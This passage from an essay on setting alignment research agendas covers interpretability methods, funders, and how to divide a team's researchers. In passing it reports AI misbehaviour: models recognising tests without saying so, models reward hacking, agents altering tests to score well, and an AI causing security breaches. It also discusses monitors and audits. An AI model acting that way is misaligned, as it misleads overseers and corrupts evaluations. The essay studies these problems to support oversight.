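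He also thinks the comparison is unfair, because research on a model's internals is slow and needs special tools, yet it has to outperform methods that don't look inside the model. Only projects that outperform those methods will survive, whether or not researchers learn anything from them. He would rather researchers commit to one of the two aims.

His main example is the natural language autoencoder, a recent Anthropic invention. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a language model as a pair. The first copy receives a list of numbers that represents the activity of the model under study at one moment, and describes that activity in ordinary words. The second copy receives only the description and is trained to rebuild the numbers from it. Training rewards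 the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

This training does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable, but they became more informative as training progressed. Anthropic used the tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's activity indicated that it took a situation to be a test, though its text never mentioned one.

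Yogesh argues that natural language autoencoders provide little understanding, because nobody can tell which part of the model's activity produced which part of a description. He adds that they may also fail at safety, because the first copy, which writes the descriptions, is a language model and can invent things. He quotes the inventors' warning that it might describe structure "that is not actually present."

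The first half of this is right, and the tool's inventors agree. Whether the second half is right depends on how people use the tool. An auditor can treat a description as a lead and check it by other means, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for the cases they report, so a false lead wastes some time. False descriptions would matter much more if an automatic monitor blocked a model's actions based on them without such a check. In a benchmark where AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than agents without it, so it works at least as an aid to investigation.

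The example also fits his story less well than it first appears. The inventors started by training a model to reconstruct activations, the same kind of target that misled researchers with SAEs, and then tested the result on audits. A team that cared only about a safety metric would probably not have started there.

DeepMind's team replies more generally that a proxy task can measure understanding. If researchers think they know why a model behaves in some way, they can test that explanation by predicting what the model will do in a new situation. A correct and surprising prediction counts as both understanding and success on the task. There is also a reply to the objection that comparing interpretability with simple methods is unfair. A developer who can catch a problem by reading the model's text doesn't need a slower method, so the comparison helps researchers see where their tools are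 worth the extra effort. There will be more such places if written reasoning becomes less informative, as Lindsey fears.

However, Yogesh is right that incentives matter, and so far they have mostly favored novelty too heavily over practical use. Orgad, Barez and colleagues complain in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers can publish an interpretability paper on the novelty of its method alone, and that reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on practical uses of interpretability, at least one reviewer flagged a lack of practical value. The field could probably rely somewhat more on metrics before they crowded out much else.

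### A task as a decision problem

In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Jessica Hullman accepts the pragmatic camp's aim but thinks its instructions are too vague. Researchers who choose a "concrete task" often don't know how well any method could do on it, so if theirs does badly, they can't tell whether it failed or whether no method could have done well.

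She and her coauthors, Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, propose writing every such task as a decision problem with five parts. In her example, an auditor has to decide whether a developer trained a model on toxic comments.

- The *state* is the unknown fact, s = 1 if the training data was toxic and s = 0 if it wasn't.
- The *action* is the auditor's choice, a = 1 to flag the model and a = 0 to pass it.
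- The *signal* is what the auditor sees: a prompt, the model's continuation, and descriptions of the SAE features that were most active.
- The *scoring rule* gives one point if a = s and nothing otherwise.
- The *information model* is the true probability of each combination of state and signal.

With these in place, researchers can calculate two numbers before recruiting any auditors. The first is the best possible average score for someone who knows only how common toxic training is. The second is the best possible average score for someone who also sees the signal. The difference is the most the signal can be worth.

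Suppose the only signal is whether a model's text looks suspicious, and that it does for 70% of toxic models and 20% of clean ones.

| Share of toxic models | Best accuracy without the signal | Best accuracy with it | Value of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 25% | 75% | 77.5% | 2.5 points |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | None |

If half the models are toxic, an auditor should flag the suspicious ones and will be right 75% of the time, 25 points better than chance. Suppose real auditors score 60% without SAE descriptions and 68% with them. Although 68% is far from a perfect score, the descriptions helped substantially, because they raised the auditors' gain over chance from 10 of the 25 available points to 18.

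If only one model in ten is toxic, the same study can't show whether explanations help. Even a suspicious model is then more likely to be clean than toxic, by 18 to 7, so the most accurate policy is to pass every model without inspecting it. No explanation could improve on that policy's accuracy, and a researcher who ran the study would wrongly blame the SAE for the lack of improvement.

The scoring rule can change this. If a missed toxic model loses five points and a false alarm loses one, passing every model loses 0.5 points on average and flagging the suspicious ones loses 0.33, so the signal is useful again. Hullman finds that researchers in many studies of human users make the mistake of explaining one scoring rule, or none, and then applying another. An auditor who sensibly assumed that misses were worse would flag every suspicious model and be right 79% of the time. A researcher scoring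 only accuracy would rank her below a colleague who passed every model without looking and was right 90% of the time.

Hullman concludes, counterintuitively as she admits, that an explanation adds nothing for a perfect reasoner who already has the model and its input, because it is calculated from them. Changing the explanation method therefore can't raise the ceiling on performance, though it can help people get closer to it. This is correct when the signal already contains everything used to calculate the explanation, but in an audit the signal may leave some of that out. Two models can write the same text for different reasons, and an auditor who sees only the text can't tell them apart, while one who sees their internal activity might. That possibility is the case for white-box monitoring, so safety researchers should calculate the ceiling both with and without access to the internals.

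Her framework works best when researchers built the test cases themselves and know the right answers. Nobody knows what share of future models will have hidden goals, or how their activity would differ, so safety researchers can't fill in the information model for the question that worries them most. She also grants that people must choose among many ways to set up any task. But the calculation takes an afternoon, and it would rule out proxy tasks on which no method could have succeeded.

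### Steinhardt's middle position

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, thinks the pragmatic and ambitious camps are each partly right. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, he credits pragmatic researchers with insisting on real behavior and data, and ambitious researchers with seeing that networks build complicated operations out of simpler ones, which a good explanation has to reflect. But he thinks the pragmatic camp pays too little attention to that structure, and that the ambitious approach is very indirect and perhaps impossible.

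He proposes training AI assistants to interpret other models. Researchers pick a task that an assistant can do well only if it has learned something about how another model works internally, such as predicting what that model will do after someone alters its internal activity. They train the assistant on huge numbers of examples, which they can generate automatically. Then they make it pass on what it has learned in a form people can use.

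Steinhardt's own example is the *predictive concept decoder*. One network compresses a model's activity into a short list of active concepts, and a second network must answer questions about the model's behavior from that list alone. On this view, a short list of features is valuable because people can inspect it, whether or not it undoes superposition. The approach also improves with more data and computing power, which Steinhardt likes for the reasons Sutton gave in *The Bitter Lesson*.

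This approach gives researchers a score without requiring them to choose a narrow safety problem or understand the whole network. But it moves the difficulty to the assistant, because two networks that train together could come to use a concept in a way that its label doesn't suggest. A person reading the list would then be misled even though every prediction was right. Steinhardt suggests rewarding assistants for claims that people can test, or for how well people do after reading them. Those rewards would help, although a persuasive explanation can also make people more confident than they should be. Natural language autoencoders have a similar design and the same weakness.

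### Where three current tools came from

If the tools that pragmatic researchers rely on came from curiosity-driven work, a field that turned entirely to safety goals might make good progress with them for a few years and then run short of new ones.

The linear probe has the most academic origin. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio were studying what the middle layers of an image network contribute, not dangerous AI. They trained a simple classifier on the activity of each layer and found that the categories became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reported probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a reward and use little enough computation to monitor the model as it works. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result, but probes had also done very well in DeepMind's test on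 harmful requests.

Steering has a more mixed history. In 2013 researchers at Google found that they could do arithmetic with the lists of numbers that represent words. When they subtracted the list for "man" from the list for "king" and added the list for "woman," the result was close to the list for "queen." Early in 2023 a group led by Alex Turner studied a small network that guided a cartoon mouse through mazes to cheese. They subtracted the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese. When they removed this difference from the network as it ran, the mouse mostly behaved as if there were no cheese. They soon did something similar with a language model. Turner and his colleagues were alignment researchers who were curious about how networks come to have goals, and they had chosen that question partly for safety. About two years later, the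 same method exposed the misbehavior of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The third tool, the *Jacobian lens*, is much newer. According to Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, Anthropic's researchers arrived at it by following an analogy between patterns inside Claude and a prominent theory of conscious thought. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to produce one fixed rule per layer for turning the model's activity into a readable list of concepts.

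Some positions produce very noisy tables that spoil the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted the activity into groups, made a table for each group and learned how much weight to give each. The new version was better at revealing the unwritten intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Safety researchers were already using the lens by November, when Shone and Dunlap used its readings, along with other evidence, to choose neurons for detecting harmful text and steering models.

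These histories partly support the worry. None of the three tools came from a project that set out to build a safety monitor or fix an audit. A strict demand for a safety-relevant proxy task could have stopped Alain and Bengio, and perhaps the researchers with the theory of consciousness. Orgad and colleagues give another example. In 2021 researchers proposed that some layers of a language model work like a memory that looks up stored facts. They recommended no action, but within a year other researchers had used the proposal to edit individual facts in a model. Survivorship bias affects these examples too.

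Ideas don't wear out with use, but researchers can run out of easy new uses for old ones. There isn't much sign of that yet. Anthropic published the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders in 2026, the year its interpretability team was changing its priorities. A team with safety goals evidently can still produce new ideas, at least if it gives some people the freedom to follow an analogy. University researchers produce them as well. The risk would be greater if most teams copied DeepMind's four steps and skipped the exploratory projects, but nobody publishes figures that would show whether this is happening.

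### A better method or new circumstances

The older approach may have been right for its time if circumstances have since changed, but if goal-led research is simply a better method, the field wasted years by not adopting it sooner. DeepMind's team gives both kinds of reason for the shift. It cites rapid progress in AI and the successes and failures of interpretability, but thinks the strongest argument is that the new approach seems to have more impact. Lindsey's reasons are mainly about changed circumstances.

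Changes in the models clearly explain much of this turn. In 2020, researchers could not study models' awareness of being tested, because no model had it. Nor could they study real attacks by AI agents, which had not yet happened, or whether written reasoning was becoming harder to monitor, because models did not yet reason in writing. A theory of impact would have had to rest on guesses about systems very different from those in the laboratory, so studying whatever looked deepest was a defensible choice. Nanda thinks the number of safety questions that people can study on real models grew a lot in the year before he announced the change.

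Two leading teams made similar moves a year apart, but they were not independent, so this is weaker evidence for the method than it may seem. DeepMind's researchers built their argument around a success by Lindsey's group, and thanked him and several of his colleagues for comments on the draft. Both teams also work for companies that release powerful models and need help with them now. No team has tried both approaches on the same problems, and the goal-led period is so short that its best results are mostly audits of particular models.

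One part of the method, trying simple techniques first, would have been useful in any circumstances. Linear probes were already seven years old when work on SAEs took off in 2023, and a researcher could have compared the two that year on almost any classification task, without dangerous models or a forecast about AGI. The field didn't make that comparison properly until 2025. The preference for research that helps within 18 months, by contrast, depends on how fast models are changing and how much outside monitoring still reveals. Lindsey's team could reasonably lengthen that horizon if those pressures eased.

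## How alignment organizations can set their agendas

An organization's research agenda depends on several separate rules, such as how long people may explore before someone checks on them and who can end a project. The organization can change one rule and keep the others. For example, a team could let its members choose any question but be strict about when they stop working on it.

### How long to explore

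DeepMind's interpretability team limits exploration with the two-week check and single extension described earlier. It also advises researchers to discuss the result with someone outside the project, and to stop every few days to ask what the big idea is. A researcher whose approach fails can try another approach to the same problem. Slower work, such as designing a new kind of network, has a longer time limit.

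A time limit on research directions helps only if enough of the good ones look promising before it expires. Suppose one direction in ten is good, and a full investigation takes twelve weeks. A researcher who never stops early finishes four directions in 48 weeks and finds 0.4 good ones on average. Now suppose she drops every direction that doesn't look promising after two weeks, and that 20% of bad directions look promising by then. If 60% of good directions do too, she finds 0.65 good ones on average, because she has time to try about eleven directions. If only 30% do, she finds 0.35 and would have done better without the limit. She breaks even when about 35% of good directions look promising after two weeks.

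The transistor group at Bell Labs would probably have failed a two-week check, since its first measurements were far from what Shockley had predicted. Experiments on AI models usually give results much faster, so the check suits them better. The Howard Hughes results suggest that a failed check should end the research direction but not put the researcher's job at risk.

### Where to look

In the DeepMind team's exploratory projects, researchers choose a realistic setting first and find their questions there. The team prefers settings that few people have examined, because they still contain easy discoveries. It is equally wary of toy models and models deliberately trained to misbehave.

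Bell's managers did something similar when they chose semiconductors as a field and let the scientists find the questions. Cammarata's work is a counterexample, because he used an image network from 2014 to find evidence against a popular theory. Realistic settings seem most useful for discovering new problems. Someone testing a general theory may learn more from a simple network, where it is easier to tell whether the theory is wrong.

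### People, projects and a reserved share

MATS, a training program for new safety researchers, funds people rather than projects. Its fellows join a "stream" led by a mentor, and each stream has its own agenda and methods, so the mentors have most of the freedom, much as laboratory heads funded by Hughes do. In one round, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows. A funder could reasonably choose experienced researchers by their record and newcomers by their proposed projects, because newcomers have little record to judge.

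Some organizations also reserve a share of their effort for exploratory or basic work. DeepMind's team wants part of the field to do basic science, and Anthropic's interpretability team has kept two areas of basic science, but neither has published a target percentage. MATS has a separate track for mathematical and philosophical work, which aims for lasting conceptual progress rather than experimental results on today's models. With a separate track, slow work doesn't have to compete every few months with projects that show results sooner.

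Kitcher's argument about diminishing returns supports having a reserve for basic research, but it doesn't determine how large the reserve should be. A reserve could also sustain a theory as unsuccessful as that of vortex atoms for thirty years, so basic research needs its own stopping rule.

### Who decides when to stop

People who have spent a year on a method want it to work, as Kantamneni and his colleagues admitted about SAEs. Outsiders can help, but evidence on expert prediction suggests they are better at spotting serious flaws than at ranking good projects. The safety researchers in the TASTE study agreed only about half the time, so it would be unwise to let one skeptical reviewer end a project. A safer rule is for researchers to write down at the start what result would count as failure, and for outsiders to judge whether that result has occurred.

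A public contest is another kind of outside check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, is running one with the competition platform AIcrowd that invites people to improve on ARC's algorithms. If entrants quickly beat them, ARC will learn that its methods were weaker than it thought. However, the contest can't show whether ARC is working on the right problem.

### Results that mainly speed up AI

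Few organizations explain publicly how they screen for findings that would mainly help people build more powerful AI. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, made its new research private by default, partly to avoid publishing such findings. A simpler screen would be to ask before publication whether AI developers would want the result even if they didn't care about safety.

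Wei Dai has pointed to a less obvious harm. A company may hold back a model because of a problem its leaders can easily see. If researchers solve that problem, the company could release the model sooner, with other problems that its leaders don't understand.

Nobody has measured whether such screens work. Funders probably can't foresee many of the uses of a safety finding, judging by the NIH's experience with patents. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. These drawbacks seem worth accepting in clear cases, such as a training method that makes models better at everything.

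### How five organizations choose

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a reputation for being "unusually theoretical and abstract," according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), but it has an explicit theory of impact. ARC describes the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*: estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, make the estimate hard for the model to fool, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

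Ordinary testing can't estimate the rate of very rare failures. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about three billion tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a billion uses. ARC wants to calculate the rate from the network's structure. Its researchers conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the structure can do at least as well. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work with current and former ARC researchers, connects this conjecture to a possible definition of interpretability based on practical value.

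ARC currently works with simple networks whose internal numbers are random, which are far from the realistic settings DeepMind uses. But these networks give it a clear test of whether a method beats sampling. The weakest step in the agenda is moving from random networks to trained ones, whose structure is much more complicated. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director calls the agenda an "ambitious bet" on the core difficulties of alignment and plans to focus mainly on advancing it for the next six months.

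The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, leads the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. The institute reports that the fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. Under the institute's *Our priority research areas*, a project must help either to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, or to design systems that don't attempt them. This is a loose theory of impact that would admit a lot of basic research.

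The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* explains that its list of topics deliberately favors areas the institute thinks the safety community underrates. The institute will also fund good ideas that aren't on the list. This approach could help because, as Myers found, scientists mostly apply for grants close to their existing work. An information theorist may be willing to work on a safety problem in information theory but not to learn interpretability from scratch. The fund's advisers include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser and OpenAI board member Zico Kolter, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

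Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, ran a similar competition that year. Its staff listed 21 research areas in technical AI safety, invited short proposals and expected to spend about $40 million. Applicants chose their own questions within the areas that the staff had judged important.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives more power to a program director, as DARPA does. Its Safeguarded AI program aims to provide mathematical guarantees that AI systems will behave safely. Nora Ammann explains in the program's updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that an ARIA program should unlock a capability that changes people's view of what is possible or valuable, could bring very large social and economic returns, and would be unlikely to come about without ARIA.

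Late in 2025, ARIA's Safeguarded AI program shifted effort from its machine learning work to its mathematical tools. It has since decided to focus its applications mainly on cybersecurity, according to ARIA's page on the program. So a program with a detailed theory of impact can still change course, at least if someone has the authority to make that decision. It is too early to tell whether the change was wise.

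Goodfire's work with OpenAI is closer to a service for one client, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire's researchers examine the insides of its models. In a description Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the main objective is to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns.

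| Organization | Who proposes the work | Who chooses | Stated criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Its researchers | Its leaders | Addresses the core difficulties of alignment |
| Alignment Project | Applicants | UK AI Security Institute, with expert advisers | Helps with either of two challenges |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 call | Applicants | Grantmaking staff | Fits one of 21 listed areas |
| Safeguarded AI | Program director and teams | Program director, within ARIA | New capability, large returns, unlikely without ARIA |
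| Goodfire at OpenAI | Goodfire and OpenAI | Both, by agreement | Helps monitor, debug and align training runs |

All five organizations state a purpose, but they apply it at different levels of detail. The two grant funds apply it to broad areas and leave the rest to applicants' judgment, while Goodfire's agreement ties the work to particular training runs. Nobody has compared their results, and most of the work is too recent to judge.

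### What cheap AI labor changes

AI models can now carry out research projects, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind*. A small team can therefore try many more directions, but people still have to choose them and check the results.

The time researchers spend choosing directions and checking results limits the gains from AI agents. Suppose a researcher spends two days choosing a direction and checking the result, and ten days carrying it out. If agents cut the ten days to one, she can try four times as many directions, but choosing and checking now take two-thirds of her time instead of one-sixth. Even if agents did all the other work, she could try at most six times as many directions as before.

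Something like this may already be happening in other sciences. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. More said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown than said it had shrunk. They also reported a shift toward safer questions and substantial time spent verifying AI output. These are the scientists' own impressions, and the backlog may have grown partly because they are having more good ideas.

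Many of those scientists have to wait for physical experiments, which most alignment researchers don't need. In alignment, the slow step is more likely to be deciding whether a result is real and whether it matters for safety. For example, an AI agent may have reached a good score through a shortcut, such as altering the test. TasteVal suggests that models can already choose experiments well when the score is clear, so people's time is probably best spent on questions that have no clear score.

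AI also influences which questions scientists consider. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that those exploring research directions often ask it what to investigate. If most alignment teams ask the same few models, their agendas could become more alike, which would weaken the division of labor that Kitcher recommended. Teams could guard against this by writing down their own ideas before asking a model.

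### Dividing a team of twenty

Suppose a team has 20 people and three years of funding. It assigns two people to check results and screen them for harm, and divides the other 18 among three kinds of work. Directed work builds monitors and audits for known misbehavior. Exploratory work investigates odd behavior in current models. Basic science looks for general theories of how models think and learn.

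The following assumptions are all invented:

- Each kind of work has diminishing returns. Its value grows with the square root of the number of people doing it, so four people produce twice as much as one.
- One person's work is worth 1 unit if it is directed, 1.2 if exploratory and 2 if basic, provided that the benefit arrives in time.
- The mean delays before the benefit arrives are 2, 5 and 15 years. The chance of arriving in time follows the deadline model described earlier, counting from the start of the budget.
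- Benefits that arrive after the deadline are worth nothing, and no work does harm.
- Everyone is equally good at all three kinds of work, which don't help one another.
- Someone else can continue unfinished work when the money runs out.

The best division is then as follows.

| Kind of work | Five-year deadline | Twenty-year deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | 9 people | 4 people |
| Exploratory | 6 people | 5 people |
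| Basic science | 3 people | 9 people |
| Checking and screening | 2 people | 2 people |

The next table shows how many people should do basic science if the team halves or doubles one assumption and keeps the rest the same. With the original assumptions, the answers were 3 people for the five-year deadline and 9 for the twenty-year deadline.

| Assumption | Five years: halved | Five years: doubled | Twenty years: halved | Twenty years: doubled |
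|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value of basic science** | **1** | **8** | **3** | **14** |
| Delay of basic science | 7 | 1 | 11 | 5 |
| Value of directed work | 5 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| The deadline itself | 2 | 6 | 6 | 11 |

The best division of researchers depends most on the value of basic science, which nobody knows how to estimate. But the exact division matters less than doing both kinds of work. A team that plans for the wrong one of the two deadlines loses only about 7% of the value it could have had, while a team that puts all 18 researchers on one kind of work loses between 30% and 57%, depending on the kind of work and the deadline. A mixture does better because of diminishing returns, so its advantage would shrink if a large group could achieve things that several small ones couldn't.

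Cheap AI labor could change the division as much as a longer deadline would. If it cut all three delays to a fifth and the deadline stayed at five years, the best division would again be 4, 5 and 9 people. But two checkers would probably struggle to keep up with that much work, so the team might have to move some researchers into checking.

Each kind of work also needs its own stopping rule:

- A directed project stops if it hasn't beaten the simplest method on its proxy task after three months. One of the checkers repeats the test on new data before anyone declares success.
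- An exploratory project gets two weeks and one extension of the same length. If it then has a promising result, it has three months to make a difference on a proxy task.
- A basic science project has a review by outsiders every year, or every six months under the short deadline. Its researchers name in advance a prediction or a problem that would show progress. If they fail two reviews in a row, they have to change their approach or join another project.

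These time limits are guesses too, and the team should adjust them once it knows how long its good projects take to look promising. Under the short deadline, it should also avoid starting new basic science in the third year, when only two or three years would remain for anyone to use the results.

### Company priorities and outside access

AI companies have more money for this research than most nonprofits, and they may favor work that also improves their products. Research and product work can overlap closely, as they do at Goodfire, which has used investors' money for both research and a product that it develops with customers. Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* lists Anthropic among the investors. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of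 2026, while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches.

A tool that explains why a model broke into a computer system could also explain why a model annoys customers, so companies have good reason to pay for it. They have less reason to pay for theoretical work like ARC's, which may never improve a product, or for research that could show that a model shouldn't be released. DeepMind's team denies that it chose pragmatic work to prove its usefulness to Google, and says it has a lot of autonomy. Even so, public and charitable funders should probably give extra weight to research that companies have little reason to fund.

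Outside researchers have the opposite problem, because they usually can't study the strongest models from the inside. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced an exception for four organizations. The evaluator METR can set its own priorities, but only for one large training run and within agreed limits. The nonprofit Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's alignment tests. A third group, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz points out that these arrangements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. Short visits on agreed subjects also leave little room to pursue unexpected findings.

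Outside researchers can do more with models whose developers publish everything. Goodfire used the open training data and tools of Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, to trace unwanted behavior to individual training examples and test ways of fixing it. A university group could do the same without asking a company for permission, and change its questions as it learned more. It would still need someone with access to a leading model to check whether the results hold for that model.
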